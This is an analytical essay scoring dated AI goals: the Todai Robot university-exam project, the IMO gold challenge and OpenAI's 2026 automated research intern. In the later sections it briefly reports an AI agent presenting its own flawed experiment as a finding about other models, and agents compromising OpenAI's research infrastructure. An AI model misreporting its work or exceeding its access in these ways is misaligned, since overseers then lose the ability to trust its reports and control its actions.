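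### The Todai Robot Project

Todai is the Japanese short name for the University of Tokyo, which has Japan's hardest entrance exam. Noriko Arai, a mathematician at NII, led the project. The team nicknamed its program Torobo-kun, though it had no body. Applicants to Tokyo sit two exams. At the time, the first was the National Center Test, a multiple-choice exam that about 800 universities used, and the second was Tokyo's own exam, which requires written answers.

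The project aimed for "a high score" on the Center Test by 2016 and a pass on the University of Tokyo's own exam in 2021, according to Tainaka's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013). Nobody defined "high", but the university publishes its pass marks every year. Fujitsu, a partner in the project, described both dates as fiscal years, which end in March in Japan, so the second deadline may have included the February 2022 exam.

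Yusuke Miyao, the project's deputy director, told Tainaka that the team had chosen this exam as a reasonable next step between shogi (Japanese chess) and everyday life. Computers could already beat professionals at shogi, and the exam's rules are less clearly defined. But the exam requires less common sense than a primary school test. Miyao's example was a factory that builds three cars a day and needs to build twelve. A child sees at once that this takes four days, but a computer that could calculate integrals could not relate cars to factories.

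Arai also wanted to work with small amounts of data. In a discussion with two students that NII published alongside Tainaka's interview, she said that machine learning accuracy rises only with the logarithm of the amount of data, and that Japanese universities could not collect the huge quantities needed. Twenty years of exam papers are a small dataset, so the team would have to find methods that learned from little data. Arai knew that this went against the direction of research elsewhere and called the project a "risk hedge".

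### One system for each subject

The team built a separate system for each subject. For mathematics, the software translated the question into formal logic and then calculated the answer. Suppose the exam asks for which values of *a* the equation x² + ax + 1 = 0 has a real solution:

1. The language software turns the question into a formal statement: there is a real number x such that x² + ax + 1 = 0.
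2. A computer algebra program eliminates x and finds an equivalent condition on *a* alone: a² − 4 ≥ 0.
3. The program solves this condition: *a* is at least 2 or at most −2.

A group led by Nagoya University worked on the language, which was the harder step, and Fujitsu's laboratory worked on the algebra. Hirokazu Anai of Fujitsu told NII's magazine that a program could solve almost any exam problem if it found the formula the examiner had in mind. A clumsier formula with many variables could take far too long to solve.

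The physics system started the same way but then simulated the situation. For a question about a weight on a spring, it ran simulations with different settings and picked the answer closest to the result. This worked for mechanics and electricity, but simulations of waves and heat were too complex.

History questions on the Center Test usually required candidates to pick the true statement from a list. The software therefore had to determine whether a textbook sentence implied a statement, even when the wording differed. In one example, the textbook says that the Kamakura shogunate, a military government, effectively formed in 1185, and the statement is that it began in Japan in the 12th century. Linking the two requires knowing that 1185 is in the 12th century, that Kamakura is in Japan and that "formed" and "began" mean the same thing here.

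Arai said in Highlighting Japan's *Driving the Robotics Age* (2016) that the history team had also given its program several thousand examples of common sense by hand, such as that people cannot cause events after their own deaths. In 2015 a world history system from Nihon Unisys scored 76 out of 100, 30 points above the average, according to NII (2015).

English was harder because the exam included conversations with a missing line. NTT, the telephone company that worked on this subject, described a program that scored each possible line and chose the one with the highest score. The score depended on whether a statement, agreement or opinion would come naturally at that point, and whether the mood stayed consistently positive or negative.

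The program wrote essays by searching textbooks and Wikipedia, picking out sentences, arranging them and polishing the result. Kuwahara (2018), in *The Limits of AI*, reported that these essays were better than most students', although the program did not understand them.

People also helped Torobo-kun read the questions. NII (2013) acknowledged that researchers had intervened in some of the language processing for that year's mathematics test. SoraNews24's *Work in progress Japanese AI program could probably get into 474 universities* (2015) reported that people first rewrote the questions in a form a computer could understand. The early scores therefore overstate how well the program would have done with an ordinary exam paper.

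### Scores in 2015 and 2016

Torobo-kun took mock exams from commercial test companies instead of the real ones. After its first attempt in 2013, researchers were confident that it would do well in exams for the more prestigious public universities within two years, according to Tes' *The 'robot brain' that could win a place at university*. Its results in the next two years for which totals are available were:

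| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Total out of 950 | 511 | 525 |
| National average | 416.4 | 454.8 |
| Points above average | 94.6 | 70.2 |
| Universities where it had at least an 80% chance of a place | 474 | 535 |

Torobo-kun's score rose by 14 points, but the national average rose by 38, so it fell back relative to human candidates. NII (2016) gave its standard score as 57.1, on a scale where the average is 50 and ten points are one standard deviation. That score is roughly in the top quarter of candidates.

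According to Press Trust of India's *Japanese robot flunks top university entry exam* (2016), the University of Tokyo's liberal arts courses required about 80 per cent, which is 760 points. Torobo-kun was 235 points short, and gaining 14 points a year, it would have needed 17 more years.

It did much better in mathematics. On mock versions of Tokyo's own exam for science applicants, it solved two problems out of six in 2013, with some human help. In 2015 it scored only 20 points out of 120, but in 2016 it solved four problems and scored 80, for a standard score of 76.2. Different companies set these papers, which may explain some of the variation.

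### Why the team stopped

In November 2016 the team announced that it would no longer try to pass Tokyo's exam by 2021. According to Inverse's *Todai Robot Gives Up on Getting Into the University of Tokyo*, the researchers said the program did badly on questions that required it to "grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". Arai told reporters that two similar scores in a row had shown the possibilities and limits of AI. The team would now develop the program's strongest abilities for industry. Glocal Khabar reported that the 2016 tests had been the last of their kind and that the team would also work on helping with children's education.

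Kuwahara later reported Arai's view that the goal had been to find out what AI could not do. Arai had expressed a similar aim in 2013, when she hoped to find out "what can and cannot be accomplished" and to set the rest aside for thirty years. She also said then that it was important to believe the objectives were possible. Finding the limits of AI was a real purpose of the project, but it does not replace the dated goal, which the project was still publicising in February 2016.

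Some of the partners continued the work. NTT's system scored 185 out of 200 on the written English paper of the 2019 Center Test, according to NII's *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*. Univ Journal reported that the system had scored only 154 on the same paper before the researchers added new technology. It added that, despite the improvement, passing the University of Tokyo's entrance exam still seemed difficult.

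### Language models take the exam

The next attempts came from LifePrompt, a start-up unconnected to the project. Satoshi Endo founded it in 2023 to help companies adopt AI. In *AI時代の組織の形と身につけていくべき能力* (遠藤, 2025), a presentation to Tokyo's education council, Endo dated the company's first test of AI on the national exam to July 2023 and its first on the University of Tokyo's own exam to March 2024. By then the Common Test had replaced the Center Test as the national exam.

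| Year | ChatGPT's score on the Common Test | Result on the Tokyo exam |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 66% | GPT-4 failed every course |
| 2025 | 91% | o1 passed |
| 2026 | 97% | GPT-5.2 Thinking beat every human candidate |

The Common Test figures come from IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams* (2026) and cover the subjects that applicants for law and similar courses usually take.

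Reports of the 2025 result conflict. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams* reported that OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, passed for the first time that year. But Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) quoted a company official as saying that ChatGPT had not come close to passing "last year". The official also said that reaching the top had taken two years, so "last year" should probably read 2024.

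The marks are also compatible with a pass. ChatGPT scored only 38 out of 120 in mathematics for science applicants in 2025, but the whole exam is worth 550 points. The lowest successful score that year was 313 for the easiest science course and 369 for medicine, according to the University of Tokyo's *令和７(2025)年度 一般選抜（前期日程）第１段階選抜合格者成績及び第２次学力試験合格者成績* (2025). ChatGPT therefore needed 64 per cent of the remaining 430 points to pass for the easiest science course and 77 per cent for medicine. That is demanding but plausible for a model that had just scored 91 per cent on the Common Test.

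In 2026, ChatGPT clearly outscored the best human applicants. It scored 503 out of 550 on the science exam, where the best applicant scored 453, and 452 on the humanities exam, where the best applicant scored 434. Its science score would also have beaten the top scores of 464 in 2024 and 473 in 2025.

LifePrompt ran these tests, and teachers from Kawaijuku, a large chain of cram schools, marked the written answers. LifePrompt profits from interest in AI, so the outside marking makes the results more credible, although the markers were not the university's own examiners. Japan Forward's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exams* (2026) reported that staff scanned the papers and gave them to the model as images, so the questions did not need rewriting as they had for Torobo-kun.

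In the same test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 496 points in science and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed every course, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* (2026). Toshin, a rival cram school, ran and marked its own test of three models. All of them scored more than 80 per cent, according to AcademicJobs' *AI Breakthrough* (2026).

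The models still had weak subjects. ChatGPT scored only 25 per cent on Tokyo's world history paper, where the markers found that its answers showed knowledge but weak logical connections. Gemini scored 80 per cent on the same paper.

### Scoring the two Tokyo goals

The delay ratio for passing Tokyo's exam is:

(2025 − 2011) ÷ (2021 − 2011) = 14 ÷ 10 = 1.4

The choice of dates makes little difference to the ratio, which is 1.3 if the deadline included the February 2022 exam and 1.5 if 2026 is the year of the first certain pass.

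The Center Test goal is more sensitive to interpretation:

| Goal | Test | Reached | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score by 2016 | Clearly above the average candidate | 2015 | 0.8 |
| High score by 2016 | 80%, the level for Tokyo | 2025, on the Common Test | 2.8 |
| Pass at Tokyo by 2021 | Total above the lowest successful score | 2025 | 1.4 |

The stricter reading of "high" fits the project better, since the Center Test was the first stage of applying to Tokyo. NII's program never reached that level across all subjects, and the team gave up its second goal five years before the deadline. In 2017 the project appeared to have failed, but by 2025 the answer to the question in its name, whether a robot can get into the University of Tokyo, had changed from no to yes.

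### The IMO Grand Challenge

The mathematics olympiad takes place every July. Contestants get three problems in each of two sessions of four and a half hours, and each problem is worth seven points. About one contestant in twelve wins gold. In 2019 a group that included Daniel Selsam and Leonardo de Moura, both then at Microsoft Research, proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI that scores enough points for a gold medal.

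The challenge's rules set no date, so it has no delay ratio, but they were otherwise unusually exact. Both the problems and the machine's answers would be in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This prevented disputes about marking, since a proof either passed the check or scored nothing. The machine would have the same time as a human contestant and no internet access, and its makers would have to release it publicly before the contest.

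In November 2023 the trading company XTX Markets announced the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, a $10 million fund. The company reserved $5 million of it for the first publicly shared model to perform at gold level in an approved contest.

Google DeepMind came close to a gold score in July 2024 with two systems. AlphaProof suggested proof steps in Lean and was trained by reinforcement learning on the proofs that Lean accepted. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a geometric reasoning program. The systems solved four of the six problems, including one that only five of 609 contestants solved. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former gold medallists, marked the proofs and gave them 28 points out of 42.

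The threshold for gold that year was 29 points. A human contestant can gain one point with a partial answer, but a system that produces only complete proofs would have needed to solve a fifth problem. DeepMind's staff had also translated the problems into formal language by hand, and one solution took three days.

In July 2025 DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the olympiad's six problems and scored 35 points, the threshold for gold. Both used general language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the time limit. The olympiad's markers graded DeepMind's proofs, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Neither company had released its model.

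| Rule of 2019 | DeepMind, 2024 | DeepMind and OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score | One point short | Met, with no points to spare |
| Problems and proofs in Lean | All but geometry | No, in English |
| Human time limit | No | Yes |
| Public release before the contest | No | No |

The 2025 results therefore met the goal that most people had in mind but broke two of the rules. Harmonic, an American start-up, came closer to meeting the Lean rule that month with machine-checked proofs of five problems, although it had not released its system beforehand either. The Lean rule was meant to make marking reliable, and expert markers were reliable enough in 2025 that marking proofs in English is a reasonable substitute. The release rule is harder to waive because it let outsiders confirm that a system worked without help, whereas for the 2025 models they had to trust the companies.

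### Forecasts of an olympiad gold

The challenge had no deadline, but several people had forecast when a machine would win gold. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI risk researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve, recorded their estimates before the 2022 contest. That year the Forecasting Research Institute also ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests.

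| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% |
| Christiano | Under 8% |
| Subject experts | 8.6% |
| Yudkowsky | Over 16% |

The median superforecaster expected the first gold in 2035, ten years too late, and the median expert expected it in 2030, five years too late. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by a factor of at least two, and over the superforecasters' by about seven, though a single result cannot prove such forecasts wrong.

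### Judging a goal by a familiar method

The experts in both cases estimated the difficulty of the exam partly from the methods they knew. In 2013 Tetsunari Inamura, another deputy director of the Todai project, described a problem that he thought would defeat even a machine that had passed Tokyo's exam. Beans are stuck with butter to several points on a metal rod, a candle heats one end, and the machine must work out the order in which the beans will fall. Inamura argued that a computer could not do this because nobody could turn the question into symbols or an equation. This was a good objection to software that needed an equation, but language models answer such questions without one, because they have learned from a vast amount of text how people describe heat and metal.

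Seven months after the team stopped, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. Transformers improved mainly as companies trained larger ones on more data, the approach Arai thought Japanese universities could not afford. Size still mattered in 2025, when Takami, Sekine and Miyao gave old Center Test questions to three fairly small language models in *Evaluating Local LLMs on Japanese National University Entrance Examination Dataset*. Most scored below the average student, although the researchers withheld the diagrams, which made the physics questions especially hard.

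However, the older methods were better than this history suggests. Torobo-kun scored 80 points in mathematics in 2016, more than twice ChatGPT's score nine years later, although on a different exam paper. ChatGPT passed in 2025 because its scores in the other subjects were high enough, and its mathematics score caught up only in 2026, when it got full marks. At the olympiad, systems that wrote formal proofs came one point short of gold a year before systems that wrote proofs in English reached it. Forecasters in 2022 had seen formal systems solve only a few easier olympiad problems, and they underestimated how quickly both approaches would improve.

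The Todai team was also misled by relying on familiar methods, but in the opposite direction. In 2013 its mathematics researcher Takuya Matsuzaki expected to reach the pass mark by starting with questions that were easy for computers and gradually adding harder ones. By 2016 that approach had stalled in most subjects, and the team gave up its goal of passing by 2021. That target was four years too early, but a straight line through the last two scores would have predicted that even the first-stage mark would not be reached until 2033, eight years too late.

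## OpenAI's automated research intern by September 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. It specified no exam for judging success, whereas the Todai team and the olympiad challengers used exams that other people had written. "We may totally fail at this goal," wrote Sam Altman, the chief executive, adding that the public should know about it anyway. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported the remark.

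The announcement was partly a forecast. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman called both dates "plausible" on a livestream. The Information described the dates as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. But "plausible" could mean a 30 or a 70 per cent chance, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

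### What counted as an intern

In October 2025 Pachocki wanted to prove that the intern could handle whole packages of work from start to finish and reliably propose follow-on experiments. By March 2026 the description had changed to an intern that would handle tasks that take a person a few days, according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026). Pachocki pictured the 2028 system as "a whole research lab in a data center".

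OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

| | October 2025 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Whole packages, start to finish | Well-defined tasks | Easier |
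| Ideas | Proposes follow-on experiments | No requirement | Easier |
| Reliability | "Reliably", with no number | No requirement | Easier |
| Supervision | No stated limit for the intern | Human direction | Clearer |
| Length | No stated length | Includes tasks of a few days | Clearer, and possibly harder |

The 2025 wording is a journalist's paraphrase of Pachocki, so small differences mean little. Dropping the follow-on experiments is a larger change, because deciding what to try next is a different skill from carrying out instructions. But Heaven had reported the "few days" standard six months before September, so OpenAI did not invent it then to suit its results.

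### What OpenAI measured

Most of OpenAI's evidence concerned its researchers' use of coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code over many steps.

| Measurement | Result, 2026 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's use of agents | Over $600 a day at list prices | Spending |
| Use at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 a day | Spending |
| Agent running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Activity |
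| Experiments per active experimenter | Highest since records began in January 2025 | Activity, helped by more computing power |
| Requests in a technical help channel | Fell | Whether agents can replace some human help |
| Success on researchers' tasks | Generally rose from January to July | Ability, where the outcome was clear |
| Successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours | Over half needed human intervention | Independence |

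The figure of 3.1 got the most attention and is the easiest to misread. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, pointed out that it does not mean researchers got 3.1 times as much done. If a researcher runs four agents for six hours each, that counts as 24 agent-hours, or three agent-workdays, even if all four fail.

Task success is much closer to what the goal was about. OpenAI used an AI program to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. But the longest tasks it singled out in its text take a person four to eight hours. Tasks of a few days are several times longer, and OpenAI gave no success rate for them.

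OpenAI published a follow-up in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), it estimated how often agents succeeded with no human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents working alone in September therefore probably failed at about two-thirds or more of the tasks that would take a person most of a working day. The improvement since March may also be partly due to researchers choosing more suitable tasks. Results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

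The follow-up also included a survey of 101 people at OpenAI. The median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team for three months' access to the best agents. This implies that six people with agents are worth about ten without them, so each person is worth roughly 1.7 times as much. The answer is a guess about a hypothetical trade, but it is a better indication of the agents' value than their running time.

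### The company as its own examiner

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticized OpenAI for choosing the goal, defining it, taking the measurements and judging the result itself. Nobody outside the company could check the work.

The best defence of OpenAI is that it published a lot of evidence against itself. It reported how often people had to intervene, warned that research would probably speed up less than its usage figures suggested, and released the low unassisted success rates two months after declaring success. Fortune (2026) called the September account "unusually granular". *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), an essay critical of fast AI forecasts, credited OpenAI with setting the standard for transparency. Only OpenAI could have collected this data, because the tasks came from its own researchers.

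This is a good answer to any suspicion that OpenAI hid bad results, but the definition still has no success rate, so nobody can tell what result would have counted as failure. ARPA's speech researchers also wrote their own test, but they set its error limit five years before Harpy met it.

OpenAI could also have given the same tasks to agents and to human interns. The closest thing to such a comparison is the opinion of Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, who told The Information in July 2026 that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks.

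### Outside evidence on longer tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reported horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, so the trend implies about 17 hours, or two working days, in early September.

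These results support OpenAI's claim if "can carry out" means succeeding half the time at tasks with a clear right answer. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) reanalyzes METR's method and finds that the doubling time barely changes, but that a systematic error in the estimates of human working time could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that size would put the 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

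The models METR tested did worse at tasks that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. This task is similar to proposing experiments, an ability Pachocki had described in 2025. Models had still improved, with the newest borderline above METR's standard and those from a year earlier clearly below it.

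The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it uses for employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment that gave the models it was testing too little room to answer. As a result, 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing, and Astra reported this as a finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor would have to catch such an error before it reached a paper.

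*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82 per cent, and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65.

Epoch's test is stricter than OpenAI's goal. Employers expect to correct an intern's work, and Epoch dropped a chart-making task because a model could usually do it. The study is therefore better evidence that OpenAI is still some way from its 2028 goal than that it missed its 2026 goal.

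Naam went further and argued that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents do in real work. The ratios in his essay imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses, and people tend to give agents messier problems than benchmarks contain. Even so, an agent that can be trusted with 12-minute tasks and sometimes finishes a three-day one is unlike a typical human intern.

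The delay ratio depends on which definition of the goal applies. Under the September 2026 wording, OpenAI met the goal on time, so the ratio is 1. The October 2025 wording required the system to reliably propose useful follow-on experiments, and nobody had shown by early December 2026 that it could, so the ratio is more than 13 months ÷ 11 months, or about 1.2. The earlier wording should take priority, but it is available only in paraphrase, so the fairest conclusion is that OpenAI met a modest version of its goal.

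### A goal with a budget behind it

OpenAI's managers could move staff and chips towards their goal, whereas RoboCup's trustees could not tell universities what to work on, and much of the league's recent progress came from companies that sold better robots. Altman called the two targets the "core thrust of our research program", and the company planned about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, costing about $1.4 trillion in total. A goal with that much money behind it is partly a plan, so it is better evidence of what will happen than a research community's hopes.

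But OpenAI was also addressing investors. It announced the goal in the same week as a corporate restructuring meant partly to help it raise money. A date for an automated researcher gives investors a reason to pay for data centres years before the revenue arrives. Having named a date, the company has a strong incentive to announce success on time, because it would lose much more by missing its target than a volunteer committee would.

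A company that controls the budget can also delay its own goal. In July 2026 OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on Astra, and the computing power assigned to that class of models fell by a further 59 per cent in a week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power, so the restrictions mostly redirected research.

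On the day OpenAI declared the intern goal met, Pachocki argued that no laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably follow human intentions, well enough to keep scaling at full speed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* noted the tension between his post and OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI misses its 2028 date, it could be because the company decided to slow down.

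### A test for March 2028

"True automated AI researcher" is even harder to score than "intern". Gear Live suggested watching whether better models arrive faster, but release dates also depend on computing power, safety pauses and competition. A better test would compare the system with people on the same research problems:

1. An outside organisation collects 50 open questions in machine learning, each about a month's work for an experienced researcher, and keeps them secret until the test.
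2. The system and a human researcher each get the question, a month and the same computing budget. People may block the system's actions for safety reasons but may not advise it.
3. Specialists rerun the main experiments and choose the better report without knowing who wrote it.
4. The system passes if the specialists prefer its report on at least 20 of the 50 questions by 31 March 2028.

The pass mark is below half to allow for chance. A system exactly as good as the researchers would win 25 comparisons on average, and would win at least 20 about 94 per cent of the time. One that won only 30 per cent of comparisons in the long run would pass about 8 per cent of the time. The test would require 50 months of human work, a little over four years for one person, which is a tiny expense for a company with OpenAI's plans.

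The questions should come from outside the company, because an outside verdict is hard to check when the evidence is confidential. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

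OpenAI has argued that the law should require AI companies to publicly track how far AI is improving its own successors, so it has reason to accept such a test. It would need to agree to the pass mark now, before it knows whether its system will reach it. If OpenAI pauses development for safety, the organisation running the test should record the goal as missed and give the pause as the reason.

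## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below lists the 36 goals that have a delay ratio or at least a limit on one. Where a goal has two readings, the broad one is harder to meet. An empty cell means the goal has only one reading. The table omits goals that nobody could score, such as ICOT's store of pictures, and contest dates, which set only when a test takes place.

| Who set it | Set | For | Test | Result on the date | Ratio, narrow reading | Ratio, broad reading |
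|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown and IBM | 1954 | 1959 | Quick, accurate translation | Missed | 1.8 | 2.4 to 13.4 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | 1967 | Chess champion | Missed | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | 1967 | Important new theorem | Missed | 3.9 | At most 6.9 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | 1967 | Music that critics value | Missed | 4.0 | No agreed test |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | 1967 | Psychological theories as programs | Missed | 1.3 to 2.2 | More than 6.9 |
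| Simon | 1960 | 1980 | Any work a person can do | Missed | More than 3.3 | |
| Minsky | 1967 | 1997 | Nearly all kinds of thinking | Missed | About 2 | |
| ARPA | 1971 | 1976 | Speech, 1,000 words, under 10% error | Met | 1.0 | |
| Reddy | 1976 | 1986 | Connected-speech system for $20,000 | Missed | About 2 | |
| ICOT | 1982 | 1992 | 100 million inferences a second | Met | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| ICOT | 1982 | 1992 | Translation, 90% accuracy | Missed | At most 3.9 | |
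| ICOT | 1982 | 1992 | Dictation, 10,000 words | Missed | 1.6 | |
| ICOT | 1982 | 1992 | Go at amateur grade 1 | Missed | At most 3.4 | |
| DARPA | 1983 | 1985 | 2 km of paved road | Met | 1.0 | |
| DARPA | 1983 | 1986 | 5 km of road with obstacles | Missed | 1.3 | More than 1.3 |
| DARPA | 1983 | 1987 | 5 km of open desert | Mostly met | 1.0 | More than 1.0 |
| DARPA | 1983 | 1990 | Fast road driving, woodland | Speed only | At most 0.9 | More than 2.1 |
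| DARPA | 1983 | 1992 | Speech, 10,000 words, any speaker | Met | 1.0 | |
| Reddy | 1988 | 2018 | Chess champion | Met | 0.3 | |
| Reddy | 1988 | 2018 | Car that avoids accidents | Depends on reading | 0.6 | More than 1.2 |
| Congress | 1991 | 1997 | Automated road or test track | Met | 1.0 | More than 5.8 |
| RoboCup's founders | 1997 | 2050 | Beat the World Cup winners | Not yet due | At least 0.5 | |
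| Congress | 2000 | 2010 | A third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned | Missed | More than 1.0 | |
| Congress | 2000 | 2015 | A third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | Missed | Cannot be calculated | More than 1.7 |
| NII | 2011 | 2016 | High score in the national exam | Depends on reading | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| NII | 2011 | 2021 | Pass the Tokyo exam | Missed | 1.4 | |
| Brin | 2012 | 2017 | Self-driving cars for the public | Missed | 1.6 | |
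| Humanoid League | 2014 | 2020 | Six players per team | Missed | 2.0 | |
| Humanoid League | 2014 | 2020 | Field 20 m long | Missed | 2.0 | |
| Humanoid League | 2014 | 2020 | Halves of 20 minutes | Missed | More than 2.0 | |
| Humanoid League | 2014 | 2025 | Field 30 m long | Missed | More than 1.1 | |
| Humanoid League | 2014 | 2030 | Match against amateurs | Not yet due | 0.7 | Open |
| Humanoid League | 2014 | 2040 | Eleven players per team | Not yet due | 0.5 | Open |
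| Humanoid League | 2014 | 2040 | Outrun an Olympic champion | Not yet due | About 0.5 | Open |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 2026 | Automated research intern | Depends on reading | 1.0 | More than 1.2 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 2028 | Automated AI researcher | Not yet due | At least 0.4 | |

The deadlines of 31 of these goals had passed by December 2026. On the narrow reading, someone had reached 11 of the 31 on time. On the broad reading, the number falls to four: both speech goals, DARPA's first road run and Reddy's chess goal. The median delay ratio on the narrow reading is between 1.3 and 1.8, and cannot be stated more exactly because several of the ratios are only upper or lower bounds. The 31 results are not independent, since 13 of them come from ICOT, DARPA's 1983 plan and the Humanoid League.

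### Numbers, chips and language

Putting a number in the test did not make success much more likely. On the narrow reading, people met seven of the 19 goals that had a number and four of the 12 that had none. On the broad reading, they met three of the 19 and one of the 12. Numbers mainly reduced the room for argument. The automated highway, the "high" exam score and the research intern all change from successes to failures when a scorer applies a stricter standard, and their original wording has no figure to settle the matter. Reddy's car did have a figure, but it counts as a success only if the scorer ignores that figure.

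The kind of target mattered more. ICOT set numerical targets for speed, translation and dictation, and met only the one for speed. Chip makers worldwide were raising computing speed for their own customers, which considerably helped projects with speed targets. Harpy, similarly, needed less than a tenth of the computing that its specification allowed.

That advantage did not extend to all hardware. DARPA's vehicle never got the fast vision computers described in the 1983 plan. The Humanoid League fell behind schedule on larger fields and longer matches because these depend on motors, batteries and legs.

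The goals that involved language also ran late, except for the two DARPA speech goals. Harpy met the first in 1976 with a grammar that excluded nearly everything a speaker might say. By 1992 DARPA's researchers had systems that could recognise as many words as ICOT had wanted for its dictation machine, but they worked with laboratory recordings, whereas ICOT had planned a typewriter for ordinary use.

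### Short and long deadlines

Goals due within five years did better than longer ones. On the narrow reading, five of the eight short goals were met, compared with six of the 23 long ones. The short goals missed were Georgetown's translation, DARPA's 1986 road run and Brin's self-driving cars. The earliest success in the table was Reddy's chess goal, which had a thirty-year deadline.

People tend to pick a short deadline when they already know roughly how to do the work, so a short deadline may not itself help. Promises about self-driving cars support this doubt. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2022) reviewed 23 dates that industry leaders had announced. Seventeen had come due by the end of 2021, and Brooks judged that none had been met or nearly met.

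Brooks judges strictly, and did not count Waymo's driverless taxis near Phoenix because there were few of them and they depended on staff. But if most of the 17 were misses, short deadlines have a poor record. Adding the 17 to the table would give short deadlines about five successes in 25, slightly worse than long deadlines.

### Tests that changed before the deadline

OpenAI dropped follow-on experiments from its description of an intern within a year of announcing the goal. The Humanoid League proposed replacing its schedule in 2019, a year before the first large changes were due. NII gave up on the Tokyo exam with five years left, DARPA cancelled its vehicle project with two years left, and ICOT gradually dropped its applications between stages. All these changes reduced the demands on the organisation that had set the goal. ARPA, by contrast, kept its speech specification for the full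 five years.

Fiona Murray, a professor at MIT's business school, followed the Progressive Automotive X Prize, a $10 million contest for cars that could travel the equivalent of more than 100 miles on a gallon of fuel. Its organisers planned one class of competitors and a single race, but ended up with two classes and two more races. Murray thinks such changes are almost inevitable, according to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012). But the organisers of a prize change the rules for other people, who can object, whereas OpenAI and NII were changing the terms for themselves.

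### From demonstration to routine use

| Technology | Demonstration | Routine use | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough machine translation | 1954 | 1963, at two research centres | 9 |
| Recognition of connected speech | 1976 | Late 1990s, in dictation programs | About 21 |
| Driverless car on a motorway | 1987 | 2020, as taxis near Phoenix | 33 |
| Driverless car in a mock city | 2007 | 2020, as taxis near Phoenix | 13 |
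| ICOT's logic machines | 1992 | None | More than 34 |
| Platoon of cars on a magnetic road | 1997 | None | More than 29 |
| Driverless vehicle in the desert | 2005 | None as a combat vehicle | More than 21 |
| Robots for disaster sites | 2015 | None | More than 11 |

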